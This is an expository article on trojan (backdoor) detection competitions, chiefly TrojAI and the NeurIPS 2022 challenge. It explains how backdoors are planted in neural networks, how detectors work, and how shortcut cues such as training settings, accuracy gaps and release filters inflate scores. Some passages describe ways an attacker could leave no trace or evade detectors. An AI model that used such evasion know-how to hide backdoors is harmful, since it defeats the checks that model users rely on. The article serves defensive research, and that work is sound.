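# Dataset artifacts and shortcut cues in trojan detection competitions

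## How trojan detection competitions work

In a trojan detection competition, organizers train hundreds or thousands of neural networks, hide a trojan in about half of them, and score computer programs on how well they identify which models have one. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern or a phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so testing it on ordinary inputs won't reveal the trojan.

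The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the classifier's training data, labeled "speed limit sign". After training, the classifier identifies plain stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The attack works only if yellow squares are uncommon on real signs, because otherwise the classifier would make mistakes in everyday use and its owners would look for the cause.

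### TrojAI and the NeurIPS 2022 challenge

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes the situation the program was meant for, in which someone receives a finished model and wants to check it before using it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three partner laboratories generated the models and ran the tests. Research teams under contract wrote the detectors, and outside teams could also enter.

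TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own models. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware analysis and large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 19,264 models across the rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. A sentiment-classification round in March 2021 had 2,664 models, while a language-model round in April 2024 had 24.

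The other large competition was held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, with a prize pool of $50,000. Its organizers wanted to know how hard detection becomes when the attacker tries to avoid it, so they trained their trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. The detection track, one of several, used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, which the organizers had trained on four standard image datasets. Some triggers were small patches and others were faint patterns over the whole image.

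### Where the models and their labels come from

A detector is a program that takes a model and outputs a score or probability that the model is trojaned. Organizers test it on many models, each serving as one test example, because a single correct answer could be luck. Some of the models must be clean, because otherwise a detector that labeled every model trojaned would always be right. The full set of clean and trojaned models that the organizers generate is called the model population.

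The organizers train both the clean and the trojaned models themselves, because nobody could be sure which networks collected from the internet were clean. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the software that the TrojAI program built to do this. The user specifies how to poison the training data, the network architecture, the training settings and the number of models, and the software then trains the models in bulk. Labeling them takes no extra work, because a model counts as "trojaned" if the organizers trained it on poisoned data.

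The organizers released 1,000 networks of three architectures for the first TrojAI round. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, each network sorted artificial traffic signs into five classes with over 99 percent accuracy. The organizers trojaned half of the networks to respond to a trigger, a single-color polygon with up to 12 sides on the face of the sign. They varied the polygon's size (about 6 or 20 percent of the sign's area) and the share of the target class's training images that carried it (about 10 or 50 percent) to learn whether either factor made trojans harder to find. Each network came with some clean example images and a file giving its label.

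Because of a software bug, four of the released models and two of the 100 test models were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger, and NIST told entrants to leave them out. Six models barely affect anyone's score, but they show that a label in these competitions records what the organizers intended to do to a model. A detector that flagged one of the six would have agreed with the label even though the model contained no trojan.

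Entrants develop a detector on released, labeled models, and the organizers score it on other models whose labels they withhold. During a TrojAI round, entrants submit their program and NIST runs it on the test models, which stay on NIST's machines. NIST published the first round's test and holdout models only after that round ended. In the NeurIPS challenge, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, entrants uploaded predictions for the test networks at most five times.

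Withholding labels guards against detectors that have memorized the released models, but not against a flaw shared by the whole population of models. Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI testers first constructed the models for a round and then divided them into training, test and holdout sets. The holdout set was a second withheld set, which NIST used to check whether entrants had fitted their detectors too closely to the test set. If the clean and trojaned models differ in some accidental way, all three sets are likely to share that difference.

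### Weight classifiers and trigger inversion

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A weight classifier is a detector trained on these numbers, or on statistics of them, from models labeled clean or trojaned. Typically, the entrant computes a list of features for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, and various measures of the size of the weight matrix. The entrant then uses an ordinary machine-learning method, such as a random forest, to find the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. To judge a new model, the detector computes the same features and returns a probability that the model is trojaned, without running it on any images.

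Such a detector needs labeled models. No theory specifies what the mean weight in the fifth layer of a trojaned network should be, so the only way to find out which values go with trojans is to look at examples. The learning method will use any feature that separates the trojaned examples from the clean ones, and it cannot check whether that feature has anything to do with a trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis also does not reveal what the trojan is or does, which makes it hard to prove that there is one.

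Trigger inversion searches for an input change that activates hidden behavior. For the sign classifier, the detector starts with clean pictures of stop signs and a wrong answer to test, such as "speed limit". It adds a patch to the pictures, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the classifier's output, and adjusts the patch step by step until the classifier gives that answer. Then it repeats the search for other wrong answers. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and compares their sizes. If a small patch makes the classifier label nearly all stop signs as speed limit signs, while every other class needs a large patch, the model is suspect.

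In principle, a person could do this without comparing the network to any others. The evidence is the patch itself, which anyone can test by pasting it onto new pictures and measuring its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

Methods that search for a trigger need a cut-off for how small a patch, or how high a success rate, is enough to call a network trojaned. Reese and colleagues note that a search in a clean object detector can find patches that work more than half the time, while a search in a trojaned model often recovers only an imperfect copy of the trigger, with a success rate of 50 to 70 percent. The two ranges overlap, and labeled models are the obvious place to look for a good cut-off. Mazeika and colleagues say that these methods do not usually need a training set of networks but do benefit from tuning.

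Some detectors also learn the final decision. TopoTrigger, a TrojAI entry from the research institute SRI, recovers several candidate triggers from a model and passes their shape, color and success at flipping labels to a second network trained on labeled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Trigger inversion can therefore still be affected by peculiarities of the model population, though a network that works from recovered triggers has much less information to exploit than a classifier with access to every weight.

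A few methods fit neither description. MNTD, which the NeurIPS organizers used as a baseline, runs each network on a set of optimized inputs and trains a classifier on the outputs. It does not read the weights, but it still needs labeled networks.

### AUC and cross-entropy

Competitions have mostly used two measures to score detectors. The first, AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Papers also call this measure ROC-AUC or AUROC, and some multiply it by 100.

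Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves. If a detector outputs probability *p* that a model is trojaned, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, about 0.69.

Suppose there are four models and two detectors:

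| Model | Label | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | trojaned | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| C | clean | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| D | clean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **AUC** | | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 0.51 | 0.91 |

There are four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. Detector P ranks three of the pairs correctly but scores the clean model C above the trojaned model B, so its AUC is 0.75. Detector Q ranks all four correctly, so its AUC is 1. But Q gives C a 97 percent chance of being trojaned, which adds −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, to its summed cross-entropy loss before averaging. As a result, Q has a worse cross-entropy than a detector that always outputs 0.5.

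TrojAI initially scored detectors by cross-entropy. To pass the first round, a detector had to score below 0.3465, half the cross-entropy of answering 0.5 for every model. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five submissions that had passed on the test set and gives their results on the holdout models. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.225 and an AUC of 0.97. Two of the five missed the threshold on the holdout models, with cross-entropies of about 0.40 and 0.41. Each still had an AUC of about 0.89, so they ranked the models well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

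A single confident mistake could ruin a team's average, and this turned out to be a common problem. Reese and colleagues recall that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1. The program eventually made AUC its main measure, which was probably the right choice for comparing detectors. But neither AUC nor the earlier average takes into account how a detector arrived at its answers. A detector that recovers the yellow square can have the same AUC as one that picks up a side effect of the organizers' training procedure.

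### When the two groups differ in more than the trojan

If an organizer trained every clean model for 30 passes through the data and every trojaned model for 40, perhaps because the trojan takes longer to learn, the extra training would change the trojaned models' weights. A weight classifier could then separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, by estimating how long each model had trained. This would work on withheld models as well as released ones, but the classifier would wrongly flag a clean model from elsewhere that had trained for 40 passes.

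Training length is a shortcut cue in this example, meaning a difference between clean and trojaned models that predicts the label but is not needed for the trojan to work. The example is invented, but organizers have faced real problems of this sort. Reese and colleagues name overall accuracy and misclassification rate as significant confounders in TrojAI, and say the program had to take care that detectors were not simply picking up badly trained models. In the NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers announced in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* that a participant had found a loophole in the first set of validation networks. They replaced the set and prohibited features that were "clearly loopholes". The amended rules (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022) still allowed every feature derived from a network's trained parameters, and a difference in training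 length would show up in those parameters.

The winning score in that challenge's detection track was 99.98 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for Neural Cleanse, the best baseline. The winners, a team from the company Exness, computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple regressors on them, which worked well on networks from three of the four datasets. Mazeika and colleagues found the success of such methods surprising and took it as a sign that inserting a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights may be difficult. They may be right, but some of the mark may have come from the particular way the organizers made their trojaned networks, and another attacker might not leave it. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that a score applies only to the dataset it came from and does not measure a detector's general quality. A high score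 reflects trojan detection only to the extent that the detector would keep it if the trojan were the only difference between the trojaned and clean networks.

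## How training differences become readable in a network's weights

A network starts with random weights, and training changes them in many thousands of small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes which way to move each weight to reduce the network's errors on that batch, and moves it slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. An epoch is one pass through all the training data.

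Weight decay shows how a training setting can affect the finished weights. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the decay coefficient is 0.0005 and each epoch has 1,000 steps. Decay then multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.99995, at each step. If the training examples never affect a particular weight, it shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting value after 20 epochs and to about 29 percent after 25. Someone who knew how large such weights usually are at the start could work out the number of epochs from their final size. In a real network, the examples affect nearly every weight, so nobody can do the calculation this neatly. But a weight classifier can learn the pattern without a formula if it has enough labeled networks in which the pattern recurs.

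### Four kinds of difference between networks

A network's final weights depend on the trojan, the procedure used to insert it, the training settings, and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The organizers filter the networks before release, for instance by discarding those with poor accuracy. The detector receives only the final weights of the remaining networks, which reflect all these factors together.

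A configuration cue arises when trojaned and clean models have different distributions of training settings, as in the earlier example, where the trojaned models trained for longer.

A selection cue arises when organizers filter clean and trojaned models differently before release. Suppose they train half of each group at a low learning rate and half at a high one, then discard every trojaned model whose trojan rarely works. If this removes 60 percent of the low-rate trojaned models and none of the high-rate ones, only 29 percent of the surviving trojaned models were trained at the low rate, compared with 50 percent of the clean ones.

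Filters do shift settings in this way. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of networks with random settings and threw out those that failed to learn. They noted that this could leave fewer networks with the less effective settings, such as starting every weight at the same constant, so they took equal numbers of each option. They weren't studying trojans and had only one group of networks to filter. A competition organizer has two groups, clean and trojaned, and usually wants to check that the trojans work, which has no counterpart in the clean group.

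An insertion trace is a mark that one method of inserting a trojan leaves and another might not. An attacker who relabels thousands of pictures as "speed limit sign" makes that class much more common in the training data, so the network may learn to favor it slightly on every input. Inserting the same trojan by editing a few weights directly need not cause this preference.

A nuisance factor also changes detector scores, but it is balanced between clean and trojaned models, so it causes errors without revealing the label. For example, the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flags a model that scores higher than every clean model in a reference set. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5 and 6 percent above that threshold. The problem hadn't shown up earlier because the paper originally measured its false-positive rate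 on models that all shared one training recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged all 50 trojaned models in that test.

A training setting such as learning rate can be a nuisance factor in one competition and a configuration cue in another. If clean and trojaned models have the same mix of learning rates, learning rate carries no information about the label, even if it is easy to read from the weights. A detector that scored models by learning rate alone would then have an AUC of 0.5, because both groups would have the same distribution of scores.

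Organizers have to balance combinations of training settings, because balancing each setting separately can still leave combinations that predict the label. Suppose half of the trojaned models combine optimizer A with a high learning rate and the other half combine optimizer B with a low one, while the clean models have the opposite pairings. Both groups use each optimizer and each learning rate half the time, so neither setting alone predicts the label, but the two together predict it perfectly. A random forest could learn that rule. Balancing combinations takes many more models when there are a dozen settings to vary.

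### How much a cue adds to AUC

Suppose that trojaned models train for 25 epochs on average and clean ones for 20, and that the number of epochs is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 5. Pick one trojaned and one clean model at random. The difference between their epoch counts has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), about 7.07. A detector that scores each model by its epoch count ranks the pair correctly whenever this difference is positive. The probability of that is

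Φ(5 / 7.07) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. So the detector gets an AUC of 0.76 without any information about trojans. A gap of only one epoch would give 0.56, and a gap of ten would give 0.92.

In practice a detector has to estimate the number of epochs from the weights, but a rough estimate can be enough. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the difference rises from 7.07 to 10, and the AUC falls to Φ(0.5), about 0.69, which would still be respectable in a hard round.

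Some settings are either present or absent. Suppose 30 percent of the trojaned models were trained with some unusual option and none of the clean ones were. In 30 percent of random pairs, the trojaned model has the option and the detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 70 percent, neither model has it and the scores tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. If a share *p* of the trojaned models and a share *q* of the clean ones have the option, the AUC is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, which is 0.5 when the shares are equal. The surviving models in the learning-rate example above, with high-rate shares of 71 and 50 percent, would give about 0.61.

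Cues of this size are more worrying when a detector that already works also learns them. Suppose a detector reaches an AUC of 0.80 through real trojan detection, then learns to recognize the unusual option. It would rank the 30 percent of trojaned models with that option above every clean model and rank the rest as before, so its AUC would rise to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86. The organizers could not tell from the score alone that the extra 0.06 came from the option.

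A nuisance factor lowers detection scores instead of raising them. Suppose a trojan raises some weight statistic by 1 unit, and the statistic otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The statistic alone gives an AUC of 0.92. If the organizers vary the learning rate equally across clean and trojaned networks, adding variation with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC falls to 0.74. Varying the settings widely but evenly makes a competition harder, and a lower score there can be better evidence that a detector works than a higher score on a narrow population.

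### Predicting training settings from weights

These calculations assume that a detector can read training settings from the weights. In 2020, researchers showed that it often can, using networks that are tiny by current standards.

Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers, choosing the settings of each at random from a list. The list included five datasets, three optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes), four activation functions, four ways of setting the starting weights, four batch sizes, and whether to distort the training images at random. They then trained a second set of classifiers to predict each setting from the weights. Of the image classifiers, 3,000 had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each, so a second classifier could use all of a network's weights as input at once. After the researchers discarded the failed runs, 1,758 of these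 networks remained for training the second classifiers and 880 for testing them.

A deep neural network that took the weights as input predicted five of the six settings fairly accurately and did poorly only on batch size. A linear classifier did nearly as well on the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function, using only 480 statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each type of weight in each layer. Entrants in trojan detection competitions compute similar features, so the features their detectors use will often contain information about the training settings.

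The training settings were detectable in different parts of the network. The optimizer was most visible in the bias terms of the convolutional layers (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), and the dataset in the extreme values computed from the first layer's filters. The method used to set the starting weights was detectable nearly everywhere, even after training had finished. In a separate experiment with varied architectures, the researchers gave their classifiers only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5 percent of a typical network. The classifiers could still identify many of the settings, though the starting weights, activation function and optimizer were generally easier to identify than the dataset.

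That ordering is a bad sign for trojan detection, because poisoning alters only part of the training data, and here even a complete change of dataset was harder to detect than a change of optimizer. A trojan may still leave a clearer trace than a training setting if it affects a few weights strongly. Training data can also be easy to identify from the weights. In *MLDS* (2021), a random forest identified which of five sources had generated a network's training data with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. With 100 possible sources, its accuracy dropped to 5 percent, and the best classifier reached 46 percent.

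Eilertsen and colleagues predicted only settings with a few discrete options, which left out the learning rate and the number of epochs. The worked example with 20 and 25 epochs therefore goes beyond what they showed, but later work on a backdoor detector, described below, suggests that training length matters a great deal.

### Predicting accuracy from weights

A difference in accuracy between clean and trojaned models would be as useful to a detector as a difference in training settings, even though nobody chooses accuracy directly. TrojAI's organizers found such differences to be a serious confounder.

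Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers with identical architectures, 30,000 on each of four datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights and its own random combination of settings. The researchers summarized every network in 56 numbers: the mean, variance and five percentiles, calculated separately for the weights and the biases of each of its four layers. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method, on half of the networks and used them to predict the test accuracy of the other half without running those networks on any images.

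Predictions from the 56 statistics explained between 98.4 and 99.3 percent of the variation in accuracy (R²), depending on the dataset. Predictions from the complete list of weights did worse, and those from the seven training settings explained 92 to 94 percent. So the weights contain information that the settings don't about how a training run turned out, and an organizer who balances every setting can still end up with two groups that differ in accuracy.

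The pattern partly carried over to other kinds of networks. A predictor trained on one dataset's networks no longer gave the right accuracy values for another's, but it still ranked them fairly well. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was between 0.60 and 0.80. For a set of much larger networks, it was between 0.28 and 0.59. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a detector could benefit from an accuracy cue even if it could not estimate the accuracies themselves.

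An R² of 0.99 overstates the danger for a typical competition. The accuracies in this collection ranged widely, and many of the networks had learned nothing. Telling a failed network from a working one is easier than telling 99.2 percent accuracy from 99.5, and clean and trojaned models might differ by only that much in a round where every model has to be good. The experiment doesn't show whether such small differences can be detected from weight statistics.

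Unterthiner and colleagues also described a flaw in how an earlier collection of networks was split into training and test sets. The collection had three networks for each combination of settings, differing only in their random seeds, and its creators had not kept each trio together. Because networks in the same trio behaved almost identically, a predictor could do well on the test set by recognizing combinations of settings it had seen in training. Withholding the test models won't prevent the same problem in a competition if the organizers train several models from each configuration and divide them at random.

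### Larger networks and matched twins

Reading weights has since become its own research field, called weight space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists collections of networks made for this research. One has more than 1.7 million entries, which vary in learning rate, optimizer, activation function, dropout, weight decay and seed.

A network's accuracy can also be predicted from its weights when it has millions of them rather than 5,000. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) trained 1,600 image classifiers with about 11 million weights each, varying the learning rate up to a hundredfold and the weight decay up to ten-thousandfold. They took five snapshots of each network during training. Simple layer statistics predicted the accuracy of unseen networks with an R² of 0.89, and the best methods, which treat a network's neurons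 and connections as a graph, reached about 0.95. On 728 vision transformers with about 22 million weights, the layer statistics reached 0.81 and the best graph method 0.98. The snapshots came from different stages of training, so the predictions may have relied partly on signs of how long a network had trained.

The same researchers ran an experiment more directly relevant to trojans. For each of three attacks, they trained 200 backdoored networks, each paired with a clean "twin" that had the same architecture, training settings, random seed and snapshot schedule. Only the training data differed. They also kept twins on the same side of the train/test split. Every combination of settings is equally common among the clean and backdoored networks, which rules out configuration cues.

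The BadNets attack used a white patch in the corner of the image as its trigger, Blended used a faint version of the same patch, and WaNet used a slight warping of the whole image. The table gives the AUC of three detectors.

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph method, single level | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Graph method, hierarchical (most accurate version) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

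Trojans could still be detected from weights after the configuration cues were removed. Even the simple statistics were nearly perfect, which is the best evidence available against the view that weight classifiers only detect sloppy experimental design. As the middle row shows, though, a detector that scores no better than chance may have missed a difference that another detector finds easily.

The result doesn't show what the detectors found. Twins trained with matched settings may still differ in accuracy, and poisoning affects training in ways besides creating the trojan. The researchers poisoned between 5 and 50 percent of each network's training images and relabeled all of them to a single target class. The ten classes were equally common before poisoning, so the target class went from 10 percent of the labels to between 14.5 and 55 percent. A network trained on such lopsided labels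 would probably look unusual even without any triggers in the images. No clean network in the experiment had lopsided labels, so there is no way to tell how much of the score depended on them. An attacker who poisoned 1 percent of the images would raise the target class only to 10.9 percent.

### Is an insertion trace a shortcut?

If the detectors did rely on lopsided labels, they relied on a trace left by inserting the trojan. This is harder to judge than a difference in training epochs. The trace identifies the trojaned models in the population and results from the insertion itself, but the trojan may not need it to work.

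In one documented case, such a mark disappeared when the networks were trained for more epochs, and the detector that relied on it failed. The detector, MNTD, classifies networks by their outputs on optimized inputs and is trained on a set of small clean and trojaned networks. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out that the standard code stops training these networks early to save computing time. By then the trojaned networks have fully learned the trojan, which is easy, but not the main task. According to the paper, MNTD had learned to give high scores to networks that seemed well trained, which in this set were usually the trojaned ones. When the researchers trained both groups to completion, MNTD gave high scores to both, and the median clean network scored higher than the median trojaned one.

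Clean and trojaned networks in MNTD's original population had the same training schedule, so the difference between them came from the trojans and was not a configuration cue. Balancing the training configurations would not have removed it. The difference still vanished with longer training, which any attacker might use without trying to hide the trojan.

Many insertion traces count as shortcut cues because the trojan would work without them. The competitions are meant to produce detectors for someone who buys a finished model and doesn't know who might have tampered with it or how. The attacker chooses the insertion procedure, and if that procedure leaves no trace, a detector that depends on the trace will classify the model as clean.

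Detecting traces of trojan insertion may still be useful. Unlike a long training run, an insertion trace is evidence of tampering, because many people train clean models for 25 epochs but few have an innocent reason to relabel a third of their data. Attackers may also not be very inventive. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues made their triggers with the default settings of BackdoorBox, a widely used open-source toolbox, and a real attacker could do the same. A detector for trojans made with common tools would be useful, much as antivirus software is useful even though it mostly detects known malware.

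The third argument is that hardly any mark on the weights is necessary for the trojan to work. Unterthiner and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights of one common type of network by the same positive number leaves its classifications unchanged. An attacker could use this to shift many weight statistics without affecting the trojan. If we take "not needed for the trojan to work" literally, nearly everything a weight classifier can use is a shortcut, and calling something a shortcut is no longer informative.

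Even the marks with the best theoretical support are not quite forced. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) considers the last layer, where a network multiplies a list of internal features by a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total. A trigger changes the features by some amount δ. For the trojan to work on any input, the target class *t* has to beat every other class *j* by a margin Δ:

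(**w**ₜ − **w**ⱼ)·**f**(*x*) + (**w**ₜ − **w**ⱼ)·**δ** + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) ≥ Δ

Here **f**(*x*) is the list of features for the untriggered input, **w** is a class's weights and *b* is its bias. The first term usually favors the correct class, so the other two have to outweigh it. Larger weights for the target class help, and the paper follows earlier work in using unusually high weights for one class as a sign of a trojan. This sign is related to how the trojan works, unlike the share of labels in the training data. But an attacker could also satisfy the inequality by making δ larger. The change would then be in earlier layers, and the last layer might look ordinary.

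In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing at identifying trojaned models from one TrojAI round. They were testing the idea that trojaned models have larger weights overall because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the average weight size for each layer separately was right 64 percent of the time, so these values contained some information about the label, but the researchers had no good explanation for it. Without one, it is unclear whether the 14 percentage points above chance came from the trojans, the way the organizers inserted them, or some other difference between the trojaned and clean models.

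It seems most sensible to judge a trace of trojan insertion by how many insertion methods would leave it. Elevated weights for the target class probably appear under many methods, but the target class has half of all the labels only under heavy poisoning. A detector that relies on this label imbalance detects a real sign of heavy poisoning, but its score is evidence only about that kind of attack.

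Huster and colleagues tested whether the marks a trojan leaves in a network's weights carry over from one trigger to another. They trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with one of two triggers or none. The clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy (90 percent for one architecture and 93 percent for the other), so accuracy was not an obvious cue. They then trained a weight classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks each time. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so it had learned something more general than the marks of a particular trigger. But the same team had trained all the networks, and the test varied the trigger but not the way of inserting it.

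Detection scores can vary widely between types of backdoor. *Weight Oracles* (2026) uses language models to read the weights of very small networks (about 2,000 weights each) and reports separate detection scores for four types of backdoor. One version of the method scored 0.97 on the type it handled best and 0.50 on a type designed to be stealthy. Another version scored 0.89 and 0.77 on the same two types. A competition that included only the easier type would have ranked the first version higher, even though the second was better at detecting the stealthy backdoors that a careful attacker might use.

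## TrojAI's image rounds: accuracy, adversarial training and release filters

TrojAI's first four rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, used networks that classify artificial traffic signs. Because the organizers knew that a detector could mistake other faults for a trojan, they required the networks to be accurate and, from the third round on, trained them to resist small changes to their inputs. They also studied which fourth-round models the best detectors misclassified. Their results are useful for judging what made trojans harder to detect, but much less useful for judging whether anything gave the labels away.

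### How NIST made the networks

The organizers' software made each training image by placing a picture of a sign on a photograph of a street, and for trojaned networks it poisoned some of the images with a polygon trigger. Reese and colleagues note that the networks in the early rounds were trained from scratch, each from its own random seed, so even two clean networks had considerably different weights. Later in the program, the organizers inserted trojans into pretrained models, which changed the weights very little and made weight analysis easier.

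NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists the first round's architectures as Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50. The second round allowed up to 25 classes of sign instead of five, and by the fourth a network could have two triggers. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, or only in a certain position or color. To teach a network such a restriction, the software also put the trigger polygon on other signs without changing their labels. Otherwise the network might have learned that any sign with a polygon belonged to the target class.

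For the first round, NIST plotted the detectors' cross-entropy against the three factors it had varied (architecture, trigger size and the share of images with the trigger) and found no strong relationship with any of them. Some models were still harder to classify than others, so something else must have caused the difference.

### Why accuracy confounds detection

A clean network that never learned to tell two signs apart will get certain images wrong consistently, just as a trojaned network does, so Reese and colleagues count accuracy among TrojAI's confounders. Suppose a clean network often mistakes one triangular sign for another. A trigger-inversion search that starts from the first sign will need only a small patch to get the second sign's label, and the result will look like a trojan. False positives were a major problem throughout the program. Many were ordinary misclassifications,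 and the teams had to add filters to their detectors to remove them.

Accuracy can also be a shortcut cue for a weight classifier if trojaned networks are slightly less accurate on average, perhaps because they must learn the trojan as well as the signs.

The organizers' first countermeasure was to test each finished network on clean images and release only those that were accurate enough. A network with over 99 percent accuracy, like those in the first round, confuses few signs, so this requirement should prevent most false alarms caused by poor training.

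A minimum-accuracy filter does little to stop a weight classifier from using accuracy as a cue. Suppose the clean networks have a mean accuracy of 99.5 percent and the trojaned ones 99.3 percent, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A detector that ranks less accurate networks as more suspicious has an AUC of 0.76. If the organizers discard every network below 99 percent, they lose about 7 percent of the trojaned networks and under 1 percent of the clean ones, but the AUC falls only to 0.75. To remove the cue, they would have to match the two accuracy distributions, for example by pairing each trojaned network with an equally accurate clean one.

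In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) used a criterion closer to accuracy matching for their collection of 3,460 clean and trojaned networks. They rejected a trojaned network if its accuracy was not close to that of a clean one, and gave a difference of 2 percentage points as an example. That would be loose for the TrojAI rounds, since a network with 97 percent accuracy makes three times as many errors as one with 99 percent.

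Accuracy therefore remained a possible shortcut cue in these rounds, but not a demonstrated one.

### Adversarial training

The second countermeasure dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. Unlike trojans, which an attacker puts into a network during training, they exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, so they also work on clean networks. A detector that finds a patch capable of changing a network's answers may have found either a trojan or an adversarial example.

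Adversarial training makes such weaknesses harder to exploit. At each training step, the program takes a batch of images and computes how each pixel affects the network's error. It shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, by no more than a limit called epsilon (ε), and then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights *w* that minimize the average over all training images of

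max L(*f*_w(*x* + δ), *y*), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε,

where *x* is an image, *y* its label, δ the change to the pixels, *f*_w the network and L its error. A larger ε means stronger adversarial training.

NIST describes the third round's design as identical to the second's except for adversarial training, which used two methods. Projected gradient descent shifts the pixels several times in small steps before each weight update. The other method, Fast is Better than Free, saves time by making a single larger shift from a random starting point.

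After adversarial training, a trigger-inversion search should find fewer patches that work by accident, so a working patch is better evidence of a trojan. The protection is incomplete because adversarial training prepares a network for faint changes anywhere in the image, whereas most of the triggers were bold polygons on a small part of it. Reese and colleagues make this point about a later image round. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so the organizers could not use a very large ε without undermining their other countermeasure.

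The strength of adversarial training could affect detectors. Edraki and colleagues analyzed TrojAI networks along with their own and found that inserting a trojan can reduce a classifier's margin, the average distance between an image and the nearest point where the classifier would change its answer. Their detector looks for a single direction in which small changes cause many misclassifications. Adversarial training is meant to increase the margin, so it could make a trojaned network look more like a clean one to such a detector. If trojaned and clean networks had the same mix of ε values, this effect would cause errors without revealing which networks were trojaned. If trojaned networks had weaker adversarial training on average, the difference in training would make the detector look better than it was.

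### The release filter and the leftover models

The organizers trained many more networks than they used. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, nearly one and a half times the number in the published rounds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalog entry for the leftovers, says that some were extras and others had failed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success rate. It doesn't give the thresholds or the number of models that failed each test.

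More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, came from a single text round. The list covers only the last two of the first four image rounds. The third had 867 leftovers and 1,584 published models, and the fourth had 1,835 and 1,583, so the organizers left out over half of the networks they had trained for the fourth round. This may not have mattered if most of these networks were surplus, but if most had failed a test, the published models were a heavily selected group.

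Only trojaned networks can fail on attack success, and this can create a selection cue only if the failures depend on a training setting that clean networks also have, such as the learning rate or ε. If every trojaned network had the same 20 percent chance of failing, the survivors would have the same mix of training settings as before.

Some likely causes of attack failure can be filtered out without giving a detector information about the label. Edraki and colleagues found that attacks often failed when fewer than about 10 percent of the training images carried the trigger, and that the size of the trigger also mattered. Clean networks have no trigger, so removing trojaned networks with small triggers or light poisoning doesn't make the clean and trojaned groups differ in their other settings. It does make the competition easier, because it removes the faintest trojans.

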